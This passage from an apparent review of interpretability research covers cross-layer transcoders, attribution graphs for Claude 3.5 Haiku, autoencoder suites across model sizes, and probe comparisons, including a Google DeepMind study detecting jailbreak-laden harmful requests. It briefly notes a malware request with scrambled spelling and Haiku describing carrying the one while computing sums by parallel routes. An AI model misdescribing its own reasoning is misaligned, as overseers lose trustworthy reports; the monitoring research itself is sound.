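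One cause is that the residual stream in many models grows longer from layer to layer. *Circuit Tracing* notes that new information can then drown out old information, because later layers divide the stream by a measure of its length before reading it. If a feature contributes 1 to a stream of length 10, and the stream grows to length 40, the feature's share falls from 10% to 2.5% unless later layers amplify it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents.

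Anthropic had already tried training one set of latents on several layers at once, a design called a crosscoder. The version described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reads from and writes to every layer it covers. On an 18-layer model, it had a lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents. However, a latent that reads from every layer can't show which layer computed something first. The cross-layer transcoder also shares latents across layers, but each latent reads from only one.

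### The cross-layer transcoder

In a cross-layer transcoder, the latents at layer ℓ read the residual stream x at that layer:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

Each latent has a separate decoder direction for its own layer and for every later one. The prediction of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up everything that latents at this layer and earlier ones write there:

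$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Anthropic had set aside this tanh penalty in February 2024 and later brought it back with a new training recipe. The team found that tanh with JumpReLU modestly outperformed the alternatives but suspected that other combinations could do about as well.

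The penalty uses the length of all the latent's decoder directions joined into one long vector, so writing to extra layers adds little to the penalty. Suppose a latent has activation 1 and a direction of length 1 in each of four layers. The joined vector has length √4 = 2, so with c = 1 the penalty before multiplying by λ is tanh(2), or 0.96. Four separate latents, one per layer, would have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(1), or 3.05. Training therefore favours replacing a chain of copies with one latent, as the team intended. In the Copenhagen example, all the copies collapsed into latents at the first layer.

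The extra directions need far more weights. In a model with 17 MLP layers and the same number of latents in each, a latent writes to nine layers on average, so the decoder is nine times as large as with separate transcoders. Anthropic estimated that training 2 million latents on Google's Gemma 2 2B would take roughly 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training 5 million on Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. With equal numbers of latents, cross-layer transcoders scored better than separate ones on all of the team's measures of latent quality. With equal training compute, they were better on some measures and comparable on others, because they needed fewer latents to match the separate ones.

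### Building an attribution graph

The team explains its procedure with an invented acronym. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG".

The first step is to build a replacement model, in which the cross-layer transcoder's predictions take the place of every MLP output. Small errors accumulate over the layers, so this model often predicts a different token from the original. To study a single prompt, the team therefore makes a local replacement model with two corrections:

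- **Frozen values:** It copies the attention patterns from the original model's run on the prompt. It also copies the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream before reading it. With these fixed, the only remaining nonlinearity is the one that determines each latent's activation.
- **Error nodes:** At each token and layer, it adds back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

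The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the latents explain anything, because even with a poor transcoder, larger error nodes would make up the difference.

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. For a source latent s and a later latent t at the same token, leaving attention aside, the weight of the edge between them is

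$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \left(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}\right) \cdot w_t$$

where $d_s^{\ell}$ is the direction that s writes at layer ℓ and $w_t$ is the pattern that t reads. This is the calculation of Dunefsky and colleagues, summed over the layers in between. Routes through attention add further terms, each multiplied by the frozen attention weights.

In an invented example, a latent for the word "Digital" has activation 2 and writes to three layers before a "say D" latent reads the stream. The three dot products are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so the edge between the two latents has weight 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The other incoming edges are 0.5 from another latent, 0.1 from a token and −0.2 from an error node, which brings the total input to 1.6. The "say D" latent is active if 1.6 exceeds its threshold. Every latent's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

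The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the team prunes it next. The team takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1, then multiplies these shares along every path to the output. Suppose the output gets 75% of its input from one latent and 25% from an error node, and the latent gets 60% of its input from a token and 40% from another error node. The token's influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and the error nodes account for the other 0.55.

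By default, the team keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the most important edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The graph for another acronym had 55 nodes at 80% and 236 at 95%.

The researchers then label the remaining latents and group those with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, three latents respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but for this prompt it matters only that the word starts with D. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method handled all the cases they needed. The simplified graph shows three main paths. Latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate latents for saying that word's first letter in the right position, and these promote "DAG". Latents for being inside an acronym also contribute. The word "National"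 has almost no influence in the graph, probably because it mainly affects where the model attends.

### Testing the graph on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original model. For the acronym, the team set every latent in a supernode to the opposite of its normal value. It calculated the changed MLP outputs over a range of layers, held them fixed and ran the rest of the model. Suppressing the latents for each word weakened the latents for its initial. The latents for "say DA" weakened when the team suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected from the graph.

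Part of this agreement is automatic. If the graph has A activating B, B activating C and C promoting a word, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights for that step and both keep the attention patterns fixed. The informative results are the effects on C and on the word.

The researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and they often had to change activations by unnaturally large amounts. Reversing the single latent for "say A in second position" had little effect on the output until they multiplied its activation by −5. These experiments are reasonable evidence for the direction of the main effects but much weaker evidence for their size.

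### The 18-layer model

The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents. When it replaced every MLP layer, without prompt-specific corrections, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The team excluded tokens that the original got wrong and those it predicted with more than 80% confidence. The high-confidence tokens are probably easier to match, so the rate on ordinary text could well be higher.

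On one prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens, rather than to error nodes, with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37% with separate transcoders. A more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for each node's direct inputs, was nearly the same for both (80% and 78%). The cross-layer design therefore helped on this prompt mainly by keeping whole paths free of errors.

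The team also switched off every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. The correlation between a latent's influence on another latent in the graph and its measured effect was 0.72. In a broader test, the team made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer, so a short path in a graph is more trustworthy than a long one.

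### Claude 3.5 Haiku

For Haiku, the team increased the number of latents to 30 million and the amount of training text about fivefold.

| Largest cross-layer transcoder | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents across all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Active latents per token (L0) | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

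The error was nearly twice as high on Haiku even though more latents were active, so the 50% match from the 18-layer model may not hold for Haiku.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a rough judgement that depends on which prompts they chose. They present their published cases as successes, and each covers only a small fraction of what the model does.

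In the simplest case, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows latents for Dallas activating latents for Texas, which combine with latents for saying a capital to promote "Austin". There is also a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened, the capital latents hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A model relying only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should not do that, so the swap is stronger evidence for the two-step route than the suppression is.

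Haiku planned some rhymes before writing the line, which the researchers had not expected. After a first line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents made the model write a line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a latent for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, either Haiku had not planned ahead or the transcoder lacked latents for the words.

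Haiku's arithmetic used parallel routes. To add 36 and 59, one set of latents estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

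### Where the graphs failed

Frozen attention hides the key step on many prompts. The team gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with three options. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that was active on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. An attention weight depends on two tokens, so one proposed solution is to divide it among pairs of latents, one from each token. With 100 active latents on each token, that makes 10,000 pairs for a single attention head.

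Unusual text caused a different failure. When a request for malware contained words with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, and the team could not trace why Haiku refused.

The graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and recognising a name suppresses them. The researchers found these latents only by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

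Many latents were also narrower than their labels. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had more specific latents, so adding latents reduces the error nodes but makes this problem worse.

When the method worked, a trained reader could often understand a graph within one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. But Lindsey and colleagues warned against relying on it for safety checks, because it would very likely miss important computations. They called it a "stepping stone" and did not expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best long-term approach.

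### Open tools and later models

Two months after the papers, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a free library that implements the method (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). It builds and displays attribution graphs, and lets users test them by changing latents. It first supported small Gemma and Llama models, and later Qwen3-4B. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such results, several groups reimplemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings. One of them, the company Goodfire, used cross-layer transcoders to study the same "greater-than" behaviour in GPT-2 that Dunefsky and colleagues had examined.

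Outside Anthropic, much of the work has used a separate transcoder for each layer, likely in part because this simpler design is cheaper. The first release of *circuit-tracer* used it partly because Google had already published suitable transcoders for Gemma. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained per-layer transcoders for a Gemma 3 model that takes images as well as text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) built a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looked for structural patterns that predict mistakes. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, may make them more accessible.

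To reduce the manual work, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group latents into supernodes automatically, which Anthropic's team had been unable to do.

### Do the graphs show the model's own computation?

Olah thinks researchers, himself included, underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder can misrepresent how a layer computes its output even when it predicts that output correctly.

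Olah demonstrated this with a layer that calculates absolute values. Two latents per input number are enough, one for positive and one for negative values, and a transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly that. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with three numbers set to 1 and the rest to 0. The transcoder learned a special latent for that input. The original layer had no such mechanism, but the latent reduced the sparsity penalty because one active latent replaced three.

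Olah's possible remedy compares how the true layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. In the true layer, changing one number affects only the matching output. Near the repeated input, the memorising transcoder responds differently because its special latent ties the three numbers together. So far, on a toy problem, a training penalty on such differences has removed the special latent but left some of the others slightly distorted.

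*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies a problem specific to the cross-layer design. In its example, a hand-built two-layer network checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer computes the two conditions and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output, so the attribution graph showed one step instead of two.

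The sparsity penalty encourages a cross-layer transcoder to skip intermediate steps, because having an active latent write to another layer adds little to the penalty. Writing to several layers also removes redundant copies of a feature, but the training loss doesn't distinguish these copies from real intermediate steps. The researchers also trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and found that its first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later ones. Separate transcoders did not show this pattern. The difference is only indirect evidence of skipped steps, since nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits.

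*Circuit Tracing* had acknowledged the risk. In the Copenhagen example, separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer version hid. But when the team compared how the two designs responded to changes, neither was clearly more faithful to the 18-layer model. Where the number of steps matters, it would be sensible to check the same prompt with both. The objection applies less to the Haiku experiments in which changing an intermediate step changed the answer to match, as in the swap from Texas to California.

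### Rework from GPT-2 to Haiku

The team had already done most of the redesign on the 18-layer model, which was far from a commercial product. The cross-layer design was therefore a response to features that span layers, a problem the team could study without a production model. Scaling to Haiku mainly required more latents, more training text and a sparsity penalty that increased with the size of the transcoder. The team also added text from Haiku's fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe already included both the tanh penalty and JumpReLU, which researchers at Google DeepMind had brought to sparse autoencoders.

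| Part | GPT-2 small, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training task | Predict MLP outputs from MLP inputs | Same | Kept |
| Strength of a link | Activation times a product of weights | Same, summed over layers | Kept |
| Attention patterns | Taken as given | Same | Kept |
| Number of latents | Tens of thousands per layer | 30 million in total | Retuned |
| Where a latent writes | One layer | Its own layer and all later ones | Replaced |
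| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU | Replaced |
| Sparsity penalty | L1 | Tanh, including decoder length | Replaced |
| Selection of important paths | Keep the strongest links at each step | Prune by total influence on the output | Replaced |
| Test by intervention | Switch off latents in one layer | Change groups of latents over a range of layers | Replaced |
| Unexplained part of the output | Not shown in the circuit | Error nodes | Added |
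| Grouping of similar latents | None | Supernodes, formed by hand | Added |
| Fine-tuning text in the training data | None | Yes | Added |

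## Experiments that run one method on models of several sizes

The transcoder's design changed between GPT-2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the effects of model size and the redesign can't be separated in those results. The same is true of the sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. A cleaner test keeps the method fixed and changes only the language model. Several teams have nearly done this, mostly on open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

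### One-layer and four-layer models

Anthropic published a small comparison of this kind in April 2024, alongside its new training recipe. Every autoencoder had 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps. The team varied the penalty λ and the activations that the autoencoders reconstructed.

| Activations | λ | L0 | L1 | Error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 100 | 17 | 0.03 | 98.3% |
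| | 5 | 39 | 12 | 0.07 | 96.4% |
| | 10 | 20 | 7 | 0.13 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264 | 95 | 0.07 | 96.8% |
| | 5 | 70 | 57 | 0.13 | 92.9% |
| | 10 | 26 | 39 | 0.18 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 82 | 30 | 0.10 | 95.7% |
| | 5 | 33 | 19 | 0.16 | 90.4% |
| | 10 | 9 | 13 | 0.25 | 83.9% |

L0 is the average number of active latents, and L1 is the sum of their activations. The error is the squared reconstruction error on a normalised scale, where 0 is perfect. In the last column, 100% means the reconstruction did no damage to the model's predictions, and 0% means it did as much damage as removing the activations.

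At λ = 5, the autoencoder on the four-layer model's MLP used 70 active latents, compared with 39 for the one-layer model, and still had almost twice the error. The four-layer model was harder for the autoencoder at any sparsity. It took 264 active latents to recover 96.8% of the loss, while the one-layer model's autoencoder recovered 96.4% with 39.

Comparing rows with the same λ is less safe. Anthropic rescales vectors of n numbers to an average length of √n, which makes λ comparable across models only if the number of active features grows in proportion to n. If a vector of that length is the sum of k equally strong features at right angles, each feature has strength √(n/k). The strength is 10 both for 4 features in 400 dimensions and for 16 features in 1,600 dimensions. But for 4 features in 1,600 dimensions it is 20, so the same penalty has less effect. L1 has a similar problem because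 it depends on the length of the vectors.

The residual stream's 90.4% isn't directly comparable with the MLP's 92.9%, because removing the whole stream does far more damage than removing one layer's output. If removing an MLP layer's output raises the loss by 0.5, a score of 92.9% leaves an increase of about 0.04. If removing the residual stream raises the loss by 8, a score of 90.4% leaves an increase of about 0.77. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found a real example in Google's Gemma 2 models. Their residual stream autoencoders harmed predictions more than their MLP autoencoders did, though both left a similar share of the activations unexplained.

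Anthropic's table gives one figure per setting, without repeat runs. The team had seen L0 move by 30% when the loss barely changed, so the gap between 33 and 39 latents could be noise, but the gap between 39 and 264 is too large to dismiss. Depth may not be the only cause, because in the four-layer model another layer processes the reconstruction before the output and can amplify its errors.

### Abstract features and depth

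In January 2024, Anthropic described latents from the MLP layers of an eight-layer model. The last layer's latents looked much like those of the one-layer model. They activated in simple situations, often on a single token, and promoted plausible next tokens. They included latents for Hebrew, Swedish and repeated letters. The most abstract latents seemed to be in layers 4 to 6, counting from zero, and included ones for causes of death, countries taking action and conflicts between people.

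A one-layer model's only MLP layer sits right before the output, so it is a reasonable guide to the last layer of a deeper model, but the one-layer model has nothing that corresponds to the middle layers. This fits the pattern Anthropic saw, though the evidence is informal. The team had not surveyed the layers carefully, and it found its examples while searching for latents that might matter for safety.

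The multilingual latents show a similar pattern. The one-layer model had latents for particular scripts, such as Arabic, while the multilingual latents in Anthropic's January notes came from models with billions of parameters. The notes give no counts or model names, so they don't show how large or deep a model has to be before such latents appear.

### Handwritten digits and artificial data

Very small settings misled researchers twice. The first case was Anthropic's abandoned work on networks that classify handwritten digits. The team found templates for whole digits, but had thought it might also see parts of digits, such as lines and loops, which a network could combine. It also hoped for an "elbow", a point beyond which extra latents barely reduce the error, which would suggest that the dictionary had captured all the features. No elbow appeared. The number of latents needed for a low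 error was close to the number of images in the dataset, and at that size a latent could stand for one image.

The best evidence that the templates were real was that each one raised the network's score for the right digit. Anthropic suggested that very small networks might be "pathological" and lack "crisp abstractions". If so, a failure on them is a poor reason to abandon a method. Even in language models, however, the team still had no proof that the latents it found were the true features.

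Artificial data misled researchers in the opposite direction, by making the problem look easier than it was. Sharkey and colleagues listed three measures on which Conjecture's 2022 results differed between artificial data and a real language model: the number of dead latents, a property of the training loss that they called "stickiness", and how each dictionary compared with larger ones trained on the same data. Researchers can check a dictionary trained on artificial data against the true directions. Those directions are unknown for a language model, so researchers compare dictionaries of different sizes instead, because directions that keep appearing are more likely to be real.

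In early 2023 the team made the two settings more alike by changing both. They made the artificial data harder, with eight times as many features as dimensions instead of twice as many. They also shrank the language model's residual stream from 256 dimensions to 16, keeping its six layers. In a random sample of 31 latents from the language model, many had a recognisable meaning, such as commas after numbers or the full stop after "Mr" and "Dr". The team marked six as having, or possibly having, several meanings. One of these responded both to equations and to words about the brain.

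### Suites of autoencoders for whole model families

Since 2024, companies have trained autoencoders for several sizes of the same open model. *Gemma Scope* was the first large release of this kind, and McDougall and colleagues extended it to Gemma 3. Alibaba has produced two suites for its Qwen models, *Qwen-Scope* and a set for chat models that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

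| Suite | Model sizes (parameters) | Coverage of the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | 2, 9 and 27 billion | Three layers, residual stream only; every layer at the smaller sizes |
| McDougall and colleagues | 270 million to 27 billion | Every layer, but cross-layer transcoders only up to 1 billion |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 1.7 to 35 billion | Every layer, residual stream only |
| He and colleagues | 1.7, 4 and 8 billion | First nine of 36 layers; every layer at the smaller sizes |

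In three of the four suites, the larger models got less thorough treatment. He et al., who used 14 high-end chips, call training a full suite "highly resource-intensive".

Lieberum and colleagues give the fullest account of the compute and storage required. Their project used more than 20% of the compute needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or over 20 million gigabytes. For one location in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, 8 billion activation vectors took up about 100 tebibytes. Storing the data for 10 to 100 days usually cost at most a tenth as much as running the language model again to regenerate it.

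Some of that storage may be unnecessary. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) kept the length of training fixed and varied the number of different activations, repeating them as needed. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a full set of 1.28 billion activations takes up 9.5 tebibytes. An autoencoder with about 16,000 latents did almost as well with 20 million activations, each seen 64 times, which take up only 153 gibibytes. Wider autoencoders needed more different activations, so the saving fell to eightfold with about 131,000 latents. It could be smaller still for the millions of latents that Anthropic and OpenAI used.

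Cross-layer transcoders are also harder to scale to deeper models, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. A 20-layer model has 210 pairs of reading and writing layers, and a 60-layer model has 1,830, almost nine times as many. McDougall and colleagues kept the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers by skipping inactive latents, but they still had to store all the weights. They reduced training time by starting from trained single-layer transcoders. On their 1-billion-parameter model, they generally confirmed Anthropic's finding that cross-layer transcoders give simpler attribution graphs than separate transcoders for each layer.

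### Settings that worked at every size

Many training settings could stay the same across model sizes. Lieberum and colleagues used one learning rate, one batch size and one value for the approximate gradient that trains JumpReLU thresholds on all their models. McDougall and colleagues then used the same three values for Gemma 3, whose largest version has 100 times as many parameters as its smallest. Both teams first rescaled the activations to a standard size, because raw activations can differ in length by several orders of magnitude even within one model. He and colleagues also used one set of values throughout, though their learning rate was about three times higher.

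This looks easier than the approach Anthropic and OpenAI took, which was to fit trends to smaller runs before choosing settings for their largest autoencoders. But those autoencoders had 16 to 34 million latents, while the widest in these suites have about a million. Settings that work on every model also may not be the best for each.

The sparsity setting needed more care. Lieberum and colleagues tried several values of λ for each width and location. McDougall and colleagues instead used a target L0, which avoids searching over λ but doesn't settle which target suits each model.

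Some problems depended on the particular model more than on its size. The Qwen team had to discard activations of extreme length, which mostly came from the first token of a text. These were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, two of the smaller models in a suite that went up to 35 billion parameters.

### Reconstruction on larger models

Koriagin and colleagues ran one of the closest tests of the effect of model size alone. They trained autoencoders with the same number of latents and the same sparsity near the middle of three Qwen3 models. The reconstruction explained 79.6% of the variance in the activations of the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3% in the 8-billion-parameter model, so the unexplained share grew by about a quarter. An earlier OpenAI experiment with smaller relatives of GPT-4 also suggested that larger models' activations are harder to reconstruct.

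Part of this decline comes from the researchers' choice to keep the number of latents fixed. The residual stream has 2,048 dimensions in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger one, so the autoencoder had about 16 latents per dimension on the first and 8 on the second. On Llama 3.1 8B, doubling the number of latents raised the explained variance by two or three percentage points. If Qwen behaves similarly, about four times as many latents would close the gap. The effect of repeating activations varied less between models. On all three Qwen models, quality rose quickly with the number of different activations and then levelled off.

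Comparisons of ready-made autoencoders can show the opposite trend. In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025), reconstruction seemed to improve from Pythia-70M to GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B. However, latents in the Gemma autoencoder were active over 100 times as often as those in the Pythia one, and reconstruction is easier when more latents are active.

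The number of interpretable latents may grow with model size. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 433 on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 14,022 on Llama 3.1 8B, which is 16 times as large, and concludes that larger models contain more for the method to find. This is plausible, but the two models come from different families, and the researchers also allowed more latents to be active on the larger one.

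### Transcoders across sizes

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a less obvious change in transcoders as models grow. They looked for latents that nearly copy a neuron, defined as those whose encoder and decoder each have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the same neuron's weights. Each transcoder for the Gemma 3 models below had about 262,000 latents, with 41 to 47 active per token. The measurements come from about two-thirds of each model's depth.

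| Gemma 3 model | Latents that match a neuron | Their share of all latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4 billion | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27 billion | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Transcoders are meant to offer better units than neurons, so a transcoder of fixed size seems to add less on a larger model. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the trend to larger models having more neurons while the number of latents stays the same. Their tests on one layer of the 4-billion-parameter model support this. When they widened the transcoder from about 32,000 latents to a million, the share of latents matching a neuron fell from about 25% to 1%. They advise using at least four times as many latents as neurons, so transcoders for large models need a lot of compute even before anyone connects the layers.

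One early result for transcoders did not carry over to a later model. Dunefsky and colleagues had found that transcoders harmed predictions no more than sparse autoencoders did on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. On Gemma 2 2B, however, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders raised the loss more than autoencoders at equal sparsity. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Gemma 2 2B is less than twice as large as the larger Pythia model. Gemma 2 2B also has a different kind of MLP layer, which multiplies together the outputs of two sets of weights. Lieberum and colleagues suggested this as a possible cause, along with differences in training, JumpReLU helping autoencoders more than transcoders, and a mistake in one of the two implementations. Nobody has yet tested these explanations separately.

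### Weak measures and untested models

Most of these comparisons measure reconstruction error or how much it changes the model's predictions, and neither shows whether a latent is useful to a researcher. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) compares a Matryoshka autoencoder with a plain one on an image model. The Matryoshka autoencoder had more than three times the error, partly because it used about 7 latents at a time instead of 379. But it had a reasonably accurate latent for 40% of the object categories tested, such as "person", compared with 26% for the plain one. The higher error on larger Qwen models therefore doesn't establish that their latents are worse. McDougall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field had no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality.

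Repeat runs are also rare. Koriagin and colleagues trained their main set of autoencoders only once for each setting, so they can't tell how much of any difference between settings is due to chance.

The open suites also cover only a few model families, mainly Gemma and Qwen, and their models are much smaller than the largest commercial ones. OpenAI did train a series on GPT-4, but measured only reconstruction error. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many separate MLP blocks. *Qwen-Scope* includes two of these, but the transcoders in Shabalin and Piotrowski's main comparison are all for ordinary dense models. A mixture of experts has so many neurons that four latents per neuron would be impractical, and Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders for such models.

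## Tests of the scaled methods against simpler ones

Sparse autoencoders reached Claude 3 Sonnet 230 days after the one-layer paper, but a method can run on a production model without adding anything useful. A stricter measure of the lag would end when the method first outperforms simpler ones on a practical task. Most systematic comparisons date from 2025 or later, and in most of them the simpler methods matched or beat sparse autoencoders. Researchers have run far fewer such comparisons on transcoders.

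The simpler method is usually a linear probe. Researchers collect texts with and without some property, such as spam and ordinary email, record the model's activations on them, and fit a direction that separates the two groups. The probe then scores a new text by how far its activations extend in that direction. To classify texts with a sparse autoencoder, researchers usually pick the latents whose average activation differs most between the two groups and fit a probe to those alone. Most studies measure success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than one without it, so random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation has an AUC of 1.

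### Probing on 113 datasets

The broadest of these tests is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which gathered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. It compared five ordinary classification methods, run on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, with probes on Google's autoencoders for the same model.

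Anyone who tries many autoencoders and reports only the best one will tend to find one that wins by luck. To avoid this, the team used validation data to choose a method for each task, then scored that method on separate test data. They did this once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Suppose an ordinary probe has an AUC of 0.90 on validation data and 0.91 on test data, while an autoencoder probe has 0.92 and 0.89. Including the autoencoder probe would then lower the test AUC by 0.02, because it would be chosen for its higher validation score.

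With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked the autoencoder on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result fell slightly. The team had expected autoencoders to help more when data was poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents is less able to fit noise. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the data, and flipped up to half the labels. Autoencoders gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

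Autoencoder probes also performed worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent's AUC for detecting the phrase "living room" was 0.99 in English sentences but fell to 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase at all. Templeton and colleagues had found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that worked across languages, but researchers can't tell from English examples alone whether a particular latent will.

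Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a biology-related task. They used each latent's highest activation in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted the same approach on 60 of their datasets, the autoencoders' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline a comparable advantage, with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the win rate fell to 8.7%. The researchers later recalled, in a post titled *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" until they built stronger baselines.

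The result is strong evidence that autoencoders have no general advantage in probing, though they may still do better in a particular setup. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that studies with positive results used different latents, classifiers and baselines, so their findings need not contradict this one.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether newer autoencoders do better by comparing eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka, on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant.

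### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested autoencoders on the practical task of detecting when a user of Gemma 2 9B wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text added to trick a model into complying), then tested them on different datasets with new jailbreaks. They also made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by quoting a dangerous request but asking only for a list of synonyms.

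An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. A single latent couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fit it and did well on further prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new data. The team had expected a few meaningful latents to generalise better than a probe that could use every quirk of the training set. Training the autoencoders further on chats closed only about half the gap.

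Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost some information. A linear probe on the reconstructed activations had an AUC only 0.002 lower than a probe on the originals on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. Testing a reconstruction only on familiar data can therefore miss losses that matter on new data.

The baseline scored 0.999, so this task could show that autoencoders were worse but not that they were visibly better. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even an autoencoder that perfectly split activations into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise better, because harmful intent may not depend on only a few concepts. A co-author of the post replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that such a clear gap implied the autoencoder had not found the right concepts. The experiment can't settle this, because a poor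 autoencoder would give the same result as a concept spread over many features.

The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, citing its own failures and those other groups had reported. It was also pessimistic about transcoders, although its experiments had not tested them.

### Monitoring GPT-4o

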